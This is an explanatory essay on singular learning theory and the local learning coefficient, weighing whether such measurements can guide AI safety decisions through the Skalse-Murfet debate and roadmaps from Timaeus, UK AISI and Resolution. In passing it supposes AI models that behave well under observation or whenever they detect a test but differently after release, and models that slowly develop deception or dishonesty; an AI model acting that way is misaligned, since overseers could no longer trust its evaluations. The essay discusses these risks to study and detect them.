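# Can singular learning theory yield safety interventions?

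## What singular learning theory measures in a trained network

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it with his students and collaborators since the early 2000s, and for most of that time few people outside his group worked on it. Around 2020, a group at the University of Melbourne began to ask what the theory could establish about deep learning and, later, about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The group's main tool is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number researchers can estimate for an existing network. Researchers disagree about whether such a measurement could ever give a developer good reason to change a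 training run or withhold a model.

### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A toy example has a few thousand, and the largest systems have up to trillions. Training adjusts the parameters until the network predicts its training data well. The loss measures how poorly the network fits the data, so lower is better. For a language model, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word or word fragment that came next. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of examples, computes which way each parameter should move to lower the loss on that batch, moves all of them slightly, and repeats.

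Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, points out that a large network has astronomically many parameter settings that fit its training examples perfectly but disagree wildly on other inputs. Training ends at one of these settings, and which one matters for safety because a network that behaved well under observation may behave differently after release.

A Bayesian statistician weighs every setting instead of choosing one. She begins with a prior, a probability distribution that encodes which settings are plausible before any data arrive. To get the posterior, she multiplies each setting's prior weight by the probability that setting assigns to the data, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. After n examples, a setting w with average loss L(w) has a posterior weight proportional to its prior weight times exp(−n·L(w)). Every new example therefore widens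 the gap between settings that fit well and settings that fit slightly worse.

### Why neural networks are singular

Textbook results about the posterior assume a regular model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), which gave the LLC its explicit definition and a practical estimator, lists two conditions for regularity. The first is that different parameters give different predictions. The second is that the Fisher information, a matrix that records to second order how steeply the predictions change in each parameter direction, is positive in every direction. Linear regression normally meets both. Its loss is bowl-shaped around the best setting, and as data accumulate, the posterior narrows around that setting in the shape of a Gaussian.

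A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. This freedom exists whatever the network has learned, so on its own it would be a technical nuisance. Other kinds of freedom depend on the solution. For instance, if a column of one weight matrix is zero, changing the matching row of the preceding matrix doesn't affect the output.

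Two solutions to the same task can thus differ greatly in how much their parameters can vary without affecting performance. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 31), the Melbourne mathematician Daniel Murfet said the theory is centrally about how different kinds of degeneracy trade off against one another and why Bayesian learning might end up with more or less degenerate models.

### The learning coefficient as a rate of shrinkage

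The learning coefficient, written λ, puts a number on that slack. Take a setting w* at a local minimum of the loss. (The loss in this definition is the population loss, an average over everything the data source could produce, and not only over the training sample.) Allow the loss to rise by at most ε, collect all the nearby settings that stay within the allowance, and call their volume V(ε). As the allowance shrinks, so does the volume. Watanabe showed that for small ε

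V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that matters much less. Watanabe defined the coefficient over the entire parameter space. Lau and colleagues restrict the volume to a small ball around w*, which makes the coefficient a property of one particular trained network: the LLC.

Halving the allowance divides the volume by 2^λ, which is 1,024 when λ = 10 and 16,384 when λ = 14. Equivalently, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify a parameter half as far from the truth.

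Examples with two parameters, u and v, show how the exponent arises. Let K be the loss minus its minimum.

- **A regular bowl, K = u² + v².** The settings with K ≤ ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area scales as ε to the first power, so λ = 1. A regular model with d parameters always gives d/2, because each direction contributes one half.
- **A valley, K = (u + v)².** Only the sum of the parameters affects the loss, and the minimum is the whole line u = −v. The settings with K ≤ ε form a strip around that line. Inside a fixed ball the strip keeps its length while its width shrinks as √ε, so λ = 1/2. The model has two parameters, but the data constrain only one combination of them.
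- **A very flat bottom, K = u² + v⁴.** The loss rises as the fourth power of v, so v may range over an interval whose length scales as ε^(1/4). That direction contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, and λ = 3/4.

The last example shows that λ can depend on more than the Fisher information. A fourth-power rise has no second-order part at the minimum, so the Fisher matrix is zero in the v direction, just as it would be if v had no effect. Half the rank of the matrix is therefore 1/2, which misses the quarter that v contributes to λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports an experiment that looks for higher-order terms in a transformer. The experiment perturbs parts of the network in 128 random directions each, at all 154 released training checkpoints, and separates the Fisher part of the response from the fourth-order part.

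Parameters' contributions to λ do not add up when the parameters multiply one another. In an example from Lau and colleagues, K = u²v⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the flatter factor, v⁴, determines the exponent, λ = 1/4. Watanabe handled such crossings with resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that rewrites them as products of powers. This can be done by hand only for small models. Murfet recalled that theoretical progress used to take about one PhD student per model.

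The LLC also depends on the choice of ball, because the coefficient of a region is the smallest coefficient of any best-fitting point inside it. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that anyone who measures an LLC must therefore choose a scale.

Researchers often call a solution with a low λ "simple", meaning simple for a given model to implement, which is different from simple to describe. Lau and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-parameter model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table, using w⁸ as the mixing weight. The identity function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the random table is simpler by this measure. They regard the example as contrived and suspect that the two senses of simplicity are closer in real networks, but they present this as a research direction, not a result.

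### Free energy and the contest between solutions

The coefficient matters for learning because it enters the free energy: the negative logarithm of the posterior weight, before rescaling, of a region of parameter space. The region with the lowest free energy dominates the posterior. For a region around a minimum with loss L and coefficient λ, Watanabe's result is, to leading order,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

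The first term is a penalty for misfit, which grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second is a penalty for the precision with which the parameters must be set. With n examples, it is possible to distinguish settings whose losses differ by roughly 1/n, so the settings that remain plausible occupy a volume of about V(1/n), which scales as n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. In a regular model, this gives the classical penalty of ½ log n per parameter.

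Subtracting two free energies gives the log-odds between two regions. If solution A is the simpler and B the more complex, the log-odds in favor of A are, in the form that Wang and Murfet use,

n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

Suppose A and B have the same loss, λ is 10 for A and 14 for B, and n = 1,000,000. The first term is then zero. The second is 4 × 13.8, or about 55, which corresponds to odds of 10²⁴ to one for A, the simpler solution. When losses are equal, the posterior concentrates on the solution with the lower coefficient, even if the difference in λ is modest.

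Now suppose the simpler solution has a loss 0.001 higher. Its disadvantage in fit grows in proportion to n, faster than its advantage in complexity, which grows with the logarithm of n.

| Examples (n) | Advantage of A from lower λ | Penalty on A from higher loss | Log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.6 | 1 | +26.6 |
| 10,000 | 36.8 | 10 | +26.8 |
| 43,000 | 42.7 | 43 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 46.1 | 100 | −53.9 |
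| 1,000,000 | 55.3 | 1,000 | −944.7 |

The complex solution takes over quickly, near n = 43,000. The odds are still about 160 to one in favor of A at 37,000 examples, but about 130 to one in favor of B at 48,000. The posterior's weight shifts from one region to the other without passing through intermediate solutions. This is how the theory describes a sudden change during learning, called a phase transition. Because the coefficient λ differs between the two regions, it should jump at the transition.

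The formula leaves out lower-order terms, and Murfet acknowledged that these could in principle cancel the effect. His group found the predicted jumps in toy models. He said in 2024 that it was still unclear whether the jumps matter in very large models, where a network learns many things at once and a transition in one part may not visibly change the overall loss.

The same coefficient governs how well Bayesian prediction works on fresh data. According to Levine, the expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum is about λ/n, provided that the model can represent the truth and that the fresh data come from the same source as the training data. The second condition is a serious limit for safety work. Levine states explicitly that the theory does not guarantee that the selected solution carries out the intended behavior. The solution could equally be a shortcut that matches that behavior on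 the training distribution and fails outside it.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute a volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead use an estimator that perturbs the parameters and measures how much the loss rises.

1. Start from the trained parameters w* and record the loss on the training data, L(w*).
2. Define a probability distribution around w* with density proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). It has two main settings. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the loss restrains the samples, and the theory recommends β = 1/log n. The localization strength γ acts as a spring that pulls the samples back towards w*.
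3. Draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch, adds the pull of the spring, and adds random Gaussian noise. A step costs about as much as an ordinary training step.
4. Discard the early samples, until the loss stops climbing, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract L(w*) from the average and multiply by nβ.

The output is the estimate of λ. A single direction, with the spring ignored, shows why the recipe recovers the volume exponent. If the loss rises as w², the samples follow a Gaussian and the average of nβw² is exactly 1/2. If it rises as w⁴, the average of nβw⁴ is exactly 1/4. Both values match the contributions found from the volumes. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an estimate of 10 corresponds to an average rise in loss of only 0.00014.

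The sampler needs tuning, and Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If the steps are too small, the samples don't spread far enough and the estimate is too low, while steps that are too large make the run unstable. The spring also has to be set carefully. If it is too stiff, it overwhelms the effect of the loss. If it is too loose, the sampler can reach a point with lower loss than the starting point, and the estimate may then turn negative, which is meaningless for a volume exponent. Lau and colleagues conjecture that replacing the hard-edged ball with a spring leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on γ.

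The estimator was tested on deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices together without nonlinear steps between them. These are the most realistic networks whose true coefficients are available, thanks to a formula by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi. Across more than 500 randomly built networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, the estimates tracked the true values closely, even when SGD rather than the experimenters had found the minimum.

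Ordinary networks have no true LLC value to check estimates against, so researchers rely on comparisons between similar runs. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, varying one training setting at a time over five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum were each associated with a lower estimated LLC and better test accuracy. Training loss could not be used to distinguish most of these runs because it had fallen to zero. In the interview, Murfet said that absolute values of the estimate in language models are most likely wrong and that changes in it deserve more trust. Further problems appear at larger scale.

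The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, but a network partway through training may be near a saddle, where the loss can still fall in some directions. The estimator still returns a number there. Levine lists the right definition of the coefficient at a saddle as an open problem, even for deep linear networks.

Researchers can also use SGLD samples for other measurements, such as susceptibilities, which track how a posterior average shifts when a training example gets slightly more weight.

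### The gap between the posterior and gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning, but developers do not train networks that way. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) explains that genuine Bayesian inference is computationally infeasible, so practitioners use SGD to search for one good setting. A Bayesian learner updates a distribution over settings as the number of samples n grows, whereas SGD moves a single setting through many small steps, often on a dataset of fixed size. Murfet said that applying predictions about growing n to training time is not theoretically justified. The idea that SGD tends to find the solutions that dominate the posterior is a hypothesis with some support.

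Part of the support is mathematical. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which SGD approximately samples from a tempered posterior, which is a posterior flattened or sharpened by a temperature. The steps must be small, the batches must be much smaller than the dataset, and the pattern of gradient noise must vary slowly across parameter space. The last condition may not hold in a singular model, because the shape of the loss surface differs so much between regions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* also assumes small learning rates, as well as smooth (real-analytic) loss functions. Networks with non-analytic activations, such as ReLU, would need a separate theory.

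The rest of the evidence is experimental. Deep linear networks appear to learn in order of increasing complexity, as the Bayesian account predicts, and the ResNet18 results suggest the same. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stagewise learning under SGD. Wang and Murfet, whose method for choosing training data relies on this link, also call it a hypothesis rather than a theorem. They cite 2021 evidence from Mingard and colleagues and count the success of their own interventions as further evidence.

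The gap between SGD and the Bayesian posterior matters more for some uses of the LLC than for others. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, treat the neighborhood of a network's trained parameters as a "local Bayesian model" and study the network through it. An LLC used this way describes the loss surface at the point training reached, regardless of how training got there. Predicting that training will reach the solution with the lower LLC is a stronger claim, and it fails if SGD and the posterior favor different solutions.

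## The doubt about usefulness and the roadmaps that answer it

An accurate LLC estimate can still give a developer no reason to act differently. A measurement informs a decision only if it meets four conditions.

1. Different readings would lead to different actions. A developer who would release a model whether the estimate came back as 10 or as 14 has no use for the estimate.
2. The reading arrives in time. A sign that a network picked up a bad habit halfway through training is worth much less once the run has ended and the money is gone.
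3. Nothing cheaper gives the same answer. Developers already plot the loss, run benchmarks and question their models directly, and an LLC estimate costs many extra training steps.
4. The action has a predictable effect. Knowing that something changed at step 40,000 does not help anyone who cannot foresee what a lower learning rate or a different mix of data would do about it.

Held-out loss, the loss on examples the network never trains on, meets all four when a developer uses it to decide when to stop training. A rise suggests that the network has begun to memorize, and the developer can restore the better network by going back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters). The measurement is immediate and takes almost no compute. An LLC estimate has to do as well as held-out loss or add something to it.

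A reading can change a developer's decision even if it leaves her uncertain. Suppose she withholds any model that she thinks has more than a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. A reading that raises her estimate from 1% to 3% doesn't change her decision, but one that raises it from 3% to 8% leads her to withhold the model.

Much of the criticism of singular learning theory is about whether it explains why neural networks generalize (predict well on examples they have never seen), rather than whether it is useful. That criticism also bears on interventions, but indirectly.

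### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked on generalization, set out his objections in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He starts with the puzzle of why neural networks generalize. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points has some 450,000 degrees of freedom left, so it will probably predict new points badly. Yet a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, classifies new digits well. It could have fit the training images and still misclassified new ones, since such a network can often fit the training images together with randomly labeled test images. Something must therefore favor the functions that generalize. Researchers call this preference the network's inductive bias.

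Singular learning theory seems to explain why models generalize. On this account, regions with a low learning coefficient come to dominate the posterior, a low coefficient means a simple function, and simple functions tend to generalize. Skalse accepts that, given the theory's assumptions, such regions dominate once there is enough data, but he denies that a low coefficient has to mean a simple function.

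Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters. One parameter is the constant term, the product of two others is the coefficient of x, the product of three more is the coefficient of x², and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Given the single data point (1, 1), the constant function f(x) = 1 and the function f(x) = x⁴ both fit perfectly. Most people would guess the constant. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, because the parameters around it can move in more directions without changing the function.

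A direct calculation does not support this. If the data come from the function in question, at enough different inputs to determine all five coefficients of the polynomial, the excess loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one per coefficient. The errors involve separate parameters, so their contributions to λ add. A product contributes 1/2 whether it must equal zero or one. The total is therefore 5/2 for both the constant and x⁴, and the logarithmic factor in the volume formula breaks the tie in favor of the constant. If the loss depends only on the point (1, 1), every polynomial through that point has λ = 1/2.

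The general point still holds. Daniel Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which function in the example had the lower coefficient, but he granted that somebody could build a model in which the less plausible function did. Lau and colleagues had already built one, in which a random lookup table has a lower coefficient than the identity function.

Skalse argues that the inductive bias of a Bayesian learner depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, which specifies the function each parameter setting produces. Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, so they are not enough to determine which functions a particular architecture is biased toward. The theory does guarantee that the expected error on new data eventually falls. Skalse calls this a "sleight of hand" because the guarantee is relative to the model's own prior, and nothing ensures that this prior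 suits the problems people care about.

Skalse prefers another explanation. He argues that the map from parameters to functions in a neural network is exponentially biased towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning functions that a short computer program can compute. He also argues that training by SGD is roughly like picking at random among the parameter settings that fit the data. Together these claims imply that training will probably find a simple function. One could repair the argument from singular learning theory by assuming that low coefficients go with simple functions in neural networks, which Skalse thinks is likely true. But he says that once one adds assumptions about the map, the theory's machinery is no longer needed.

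Skalse also complains that the theory describes learning with unlimited data, where classical statistics already explains why any well-behaved learner generalizes. His other complaint is that it assumes a smooth (analytic) loss. He describes a two-parameter loss that is not analytic and has valleys that cross. A random walk on it spends most of its time away from the crossing, even though the crossing is the most singular point.

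Skalse does not claim that the theory is useless for interventions. He argues that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice, so he rejects the common complaint that developers don't train networks by Bayesian updating. He also expects the theory to help with sudden changes during training, including grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize. Detecting sudden changes was the goal of the first roadmaps.

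### Murfet's replies and concessions

In his reply, Murfet splits the puzzle of generalization into two questions. The first is how any model with more parameters than data can generalize at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, though some points remain open, such as whether results for unlimited data apply to real datasets and how Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on the data people actually have. Murfet concedes that existing results are far from answering this. The theory does not yet identify what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, and nobody has said precisely what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse responded that he could not have described his own criticism better.

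Murfet still claims some progress on the harder question. He uses a result of Watanabe's for the expected error on new data, in the version that averages over samples from the posterior:

G(n) ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

Here L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution, n is the number of examples, and ν is the singular fluctuation, a second quantity from Watanabe's theory. If λ + ν is 1,000 and n is a million, the second term adds 0.001 to the loss. Explaining why networks generalize then means explaining why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction is relevant and not trivial, but he still thinks studying the parameter-function map leads closer to a solution.

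They also agreed that the LLC differs from Kolmogorov complexity. Murfet describes the LLC as what it takes, per sample, to refine a parameter setting that is already almost right, so the same function can have a high LLC in one architecture and a low one in another.

Murfet also conceded that some introductory posts had encouraged the belief that the theory had explained why neural networks generalize. He had met people, at a meeting in Berkeley and elsewhere, who believed this. For the time being, he thought the theory's value lay in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge in a network during training.

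The exchange shows that a single LLC reading is of limited use to a developer. A model that follows instructions and one that has learned a shortcut can both have a low coefficient. Before acting on a reading, a developer needs additional evidence that links the coefficient, or a change in it, to behavior.

### The doubt about interventions

*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024), by Olli Järviniemi, is a conversation between two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice asks how useful the theory is in practice, and Bob offers three results. In a toy network, sharp drops in the loss coincided with sharp changes in the LLC. Networks that had memorized a table of modular additions (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) had very different LLCs from networks that had learned the general rule. In a language model with 3 million parameters, the LLC helped researchers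 identify stages of training, such as the stage in which the model learns common word pairs. Alice is impressed, but she replies that one can plot the LLC and notice that something has changed, "but what then?", and Bob has to leave before he can answer.

All three results have trouble meeting the requirement that no easier method gives the same answer. A researcher can check whether a network has learned to add by giving it a few sums it hasn't seen, and can find out when a language model learns word pairs by testing for them at each checkpoint. These experiments confirm predictions of the theory, which is a reason to trust the measurement but isn't enough to make it useful. None of Bob's three results comes from the cases that worry safety researchers most, in which a direct test fails, for instance because a model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

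Skeptics also doubt that large models have distinct transitions. Such a model learns many thousands of things, and even if it learns each one abruptly, thousands of small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve. A tendency to deceive might form slowly and be spread over a large share of the parameters, in which case the LLC curve would show no sharp change when the tendency appeared. Some skeptics also said they saw no reason why the theory would help predict generalization or detect anomalies (inputs that a network handles in an unusual way).

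Another objection is that the theory, even if its mathematics is correct, may add little to a simpler argument. If we divide parameter space into a fine grid and count the points that produce each function, a random search will probably find a function with many points. This count doesn't capture how the volumes behave as the grid becomes ever finer and the data grow without limit, but that detail can be irrelevant to the model's behavior. For example, if a model computes f(x) = uvx and the data call for f(x) = 0, the loss is zero wherever u = 0 or v = 0. The theory predicts a preference for settings near the point where both are zero. But every setting on the two lines gives the same function, so knowing which ones training favors doesn't help predict what the model will do. The detail matters only when competing settings produce different functions, or when training stops short of the minimum.

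Proponents answer several of these points. They accept that researchers can test for any particular ability, but note that someone has to think of the test first. Under the free energy formula, the LLC can fall while the loss stays almost level, as the network moves to a simpler solution of about the same quality. Timaeus, the main organization that applies the theory to alignment, reports that the LLC has revealed stage boundaries that the loss does not show. It also answers the worry about overlapping transitions with refined versions of the LLC, which perturb only one part of a network or measure the loss on only one kind of data. Researchers used them to follow single attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words, as some heads came to specialize in computer code.

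These answers strengthen the case but don't complete it. Something that doesn't show up in the loss curve is "hidden" only in a weak sense, because developers can easily check many other signals, such as benchmark scores and parameter sizes. A convincing demonstration would use the LLC or a related measurement to correctly predict later model behavior that ordinary testing had missed.

### Timaeus: from detecting transitions to frontier models

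Hoogland, Murfet and others founded Timaeus in October 2023. In its announcement, it proposed "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a network as it trains. Timaeus assumed that phase transitions organize learning, and planned to start with small systems in which transitions definitely exist, learn to detect and classify them, and then move on to larger systems. The goal was to build evaluation tools that prevent dangerous capabilities, values and behaviors from developing, so the tools would inform the decision whether to let a training run continue unchanged.

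Such a tool would do well on timing, since it would warn developers during training. But the plan did not explain how a developer would tell a dangerous transition from the many harmless ones, or what she should do after a warning. Timaeus thought the strongest critique was that, although transitions certainly occur in neural networks, nobody knew how common they are or whether they make a good target for alignment work. It called the approach a good investment if many of the important structures form in transitions, and made finding out whether they do one of its top priorities.

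Timaeus's review of 2024, published in early 2025, reports progress on the science and on scale. In one experiment, researchers trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to solve small regression problems from examples in the prompt. The networks memorized the problems when the training data contained few distinct ones, and learned a general method when it contained many. For numbers in between, they first learned the general method and later switched to memorization, which fitted the training data better but had a higher LLC. In the theory, this is a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity. The example is suggestive for safety because the more desirable solution was temporary, and the improving training loss was a reason to continue training.

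The organization says it can now take the measurements on models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples from a handful of sampling runs often give consistent estimates, and the number of samples needed grows much more slowly than the model. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample from its local posterior. If that holds for frontier models, the compute required is no longer a decisive objection, although another signal may still do the same job with less compute.

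Timaeus acknowledged that validating the theory does not show that it will improve safety, and it had not yet been able to apply its research to safety directly. It promised specific applications for 2025, two of them in partnership with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

- "Singular psychometrics" would separate benchmark scores that a model earned by memorizing from scores that reflect real ability. A developer or regulator could then decide how much weight to give a result before release.
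- A project on weight exfiltration, the theft of a model's parameters, would look for theoretical limits on how far anyone can compress a model. A thief has less to smuggle out if the file is small, so such a limit could help a developer decide how strictly to restrict outgoing data.
- Other projects would predict how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training), to malicious fine-tuning, and to backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off. The result could decide whether a model needs more safety training.

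Timaeus expected to finish the first two projects by April 2025 and hoped to show concrete safety improvements for current frontier models within 6 to 12 months. Its goals had expanded from monitoring training to shaping it, and beyond two years it aimed to develop new ways of choosing the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's preferences between answers.

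### Choosing data to favor the intended solution

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), including Murfet, argue for shaping training through data in their position paper *You Are What You Eat*. They observe that current alignment methods mostly work by changing what a model trains on, such as examples of good answers in instruction tuning and human preferences in RLHF. The data influence behavior only indirectly. They shape the loss landscape, the landscape guides training, training builds internal structures, and those structures produce the behavior. Developers control the data and observe the resulting behavior. Since models that perform equally well on the training data may still behave differently after release, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider standard testing insufficient for assurances about widely deployed general-purpose systems.

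Their central example uses the free energy formula to compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex one that does what the developer intended. The data are flawless in the sense that the aligned solution has the lower loss, but the posterior may still favor the misaligned solution when the dataset is small. With the numbers used earlier (λ = 10 for the simple solution, λ = 14 for the complex one, and a difference in loss of 0.001), the posterior starts to favor the aligned solution only at about 43,000 examples.

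By the same arithmetic, a developer could favor the aligned solution by changing the training data. Suppose the loss differs by 0.001 because the two solutions disagree on one example in a thousand, where the misaligned solution has a loss higher by 1. If the developer makes such examples ten times as common, the difference grows to 0.01, and the aligned solution becomes the preferred solution after about 3,200 examples instead of 43,000. This is only a sketch, because changing the data also changes the loss landscape and therefore both coefficients.

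The example could help decide which data to use, but it relies on the unproven link between SGD and the posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues openly assume that link, treating more training steps as equivalent to more samples. If the assumption is wrong, the formula may be a poor predictor of when training starts to favor the aligned solution.

A developer who already knows which examples separate the two solutions would add more of them without consulting any theory. The mathematics would be useful if it helped developers find those examples when nobody knows what the misaligned solution looks like, or work out how many are enough. The formula also contains only losses and coefficients. Researchers supply the labels "aligned" and "misaligned", and the formula would work the same way if the labels were swapped.

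Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections to their position: alignment may not require a structural understanding of generalization, and such an understanding may be out of reach. They answer that people should not expect to handle a powerful and dangerous technology safely with only shallow, empirical knowledge of how it develops, and that a difficult project can still be necessary. These answers support doing the research, but they do not show that the measurements now available inform any decision. Someone could also accept both answers and still doubt that the LLC is the right place to begin.

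Jesse Hoogland developed the plan in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. He compared AI developers to the builders of early steam engines, who improved their machines by trial and error and suffered boiler explosions before anyone understood thermodynamics. His long-term goal is "patterning", in which alignment researchers would work back from the behavior they want to the training data that would produce it, as materials scientists can sometimes work back from the properties they want in a material to a recipe for making it.

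The tool for this is the susceptibility. Let φ be some property of a model that one can average over the posterior, such as its loss on a set of test questions, and let h be the size of a small change in the training data. Then

⟨φ⟩ after the change ≈ ⟨φ⟩ before the change + χ·h

where χ is the susceptibility. A researcher who has measured χ for many possible changes can look for the combination that moves φ in the desired direction. Of the four conditions, this speaks most directly to the one about predictable effects, which the 2023 plan had left aside.

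The approximation holds for small changes. The conditions a model meets after release may differ greatly from its training data, and Hoogland acknowledged that predicting behavior there could require further terms of the expansion, in h² and beyond. He hoped that two or so would be enough, as is often the case in physics. He also said that work up to then had mostly aimed to understand the learning process, and that attempts to steer it had only recently begun. He mentioned one simple experiment, which changed the training data to try to remove a feature from a model. Two years after Timaeus began, its own account therefore offered little evidence on interventions. Wang and Murfet published their first results with patterning in 2026.

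### The questions of the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda that lists open problems for outside researchers, breaks the path from measurement to intervention into smaller steps. It starts from the observation that training runs with identical architectures can end in very different states, some harmless and others possibly deceptive. The agenda calls these states attractors and sets out four questions about them.

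1. Which large-scale variables distinguish the phases of training? Singular learning theory suggests tracking the training loss and the LLC.
2. Which conditions, such as the learning rate or the order of the data, reliably lead to a particular end state?
3. Can developers monitor those variables cheaply enough during large runs to intervene early?
4. What means of control exist, and does any reliable theory explain why they work? A single well-timed intervention might be enough, or a run might need constant correction.

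The four questions closely match the conditions for a useful measurement, but they leave out a comparison with simpler signals. Without a variable that separates good outcomes from bad ones, no reading would justify a change of plan. The question about monitoring during the run covers timing and cost, and the questions about training conditions and control cover whether effects are predictable. A project could answer all four without showing whether a good set of behavioral tests would have done as well.

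Only one of these four questions, the one about variables, mentions singular learning theory, and only as one suggestion. UK AISI does not claim that the LLC can separate safe runs from unsafe ones. It lists a version of that claim as an open problem elsewhere in the agenda, asking whether measures such as the LLC, taken during training or fine-tuning, can predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. This is a good question because an experiment could show that they can't. A researcher could record the LLC through many fine-tuning runs, note when each model begins to give dishonest answers, and check whether the LLC changed first. If it changed at the same time as the answers or later, it would give no early warning.

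UK AISI also asks whether susceptibilities could show what change in the training data would produce a desired change in behavior. This is close to Hoogland's idea of patterning, but UK AISI presents it as a problem to solve rather than a plan. The agenda says early answers would be useful because developers could step in before a model does harm and before they have spent the money on training it.

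### Resolution: knobs without settings

In 2026 several of the people behind these plans came together in Resolution, a nonprofit research organization that first launched as Sequent. It brings together researchers from AISI's Alignment Team and Timaeus, and its founders include Murfet, Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. They want reasons to be confident, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will behave as intended. They are pursuing several lines of theory in parallel because they think no single one is very likely to succeed.

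In the founders' metaphor, singular learning theory might supply the "knobs", meaning when to intervene to most influence a model's behavior, but it cannot supply the settings, meaning what that behavior should be. This claim is narrower than the one in the 2023 announcement and easier to defend. It is consistent with what Murfet had conceded to Skalse and with the position paper's example. A coefficient can help to show which of two solutions training will favor and what might change that outcome, but somebody has to decide which solution is the good one.

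For the settings, Resolution proposes scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. Learning theory would identify the periods of training and the kinds of variation that matter most, and developers would concentrate their limited supply of careful human judgment there. Even roughly right guidance would be valuable, because expert judgment is expensive.

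Learning theory might also help developers choose between oversight methods. Theorists can sometimes show that a debate has a safe equilibrium, a state in which honesty wins and neither side gains by changing its strategy, but the proof is useless if training never reaches that state. Resolution aims to use learning theory and game theory together to show which equilibria practical training can reach. UK AISI also asks whether learning theory can detect that a model has settled at a local minimum. A negative LLC estimate is a crude hint that it hasn't, since the estimate can turn negative when the sampler finds a lower loss nearby. Training a little longer and watching the loss would often reveal the same thing with less computation.

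An intervention is useful only if its effect is known, and knowing when a network is easiest to influence is only part of that. When small changes have large consequences, a mistaken change also does the most damage, so anyone intervening then needs to know the direction of the effect as well as its size. Susceptibilities could in principle provide the direction, but the LLC does not, because it is a single number for the whole network.

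### Promises that can be tested

The roadmaps differ in how easily anyone could find them wrong.

| Roadmap | Decision it would inform | What would count as success | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, 2023 | Whether to continue a training run | An alarm that precedes a dangerous ability and beats ordinary tests | None |
| Timaeus, review of 2024 | How far to trust a benchmark score | A method that separates memorized from genuine performance | April 2025 |
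| Timaeus, review of 2024 | How to protect a model's parameters | A limit on how far anyone can compress a model | April 2025 |
| Timaeus, review of 2024 | Whether safety training is robust enough | A demonstrated improvement in a current frontier model | 6 to 12 months |
| Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues | Which data to train on | Data chosen by theory that produce the intended behavior in new situations | None |
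| UK AISI | When to intervene in a run | An LLC signal that comes before a change in honesty or capability | None |
| Resolution | Where to spend human oversight | Better results than the same oversight spread evenly | None |

Only Timaeus's promises for 2025 had dates, and those dates have passed. The others can still be tested, but without deadlines, researchers can always ask for more time. UK AISI's question about honesty is the easiest to turn into an experiment because it specifies both the measurement and the event that the measurement should predict.

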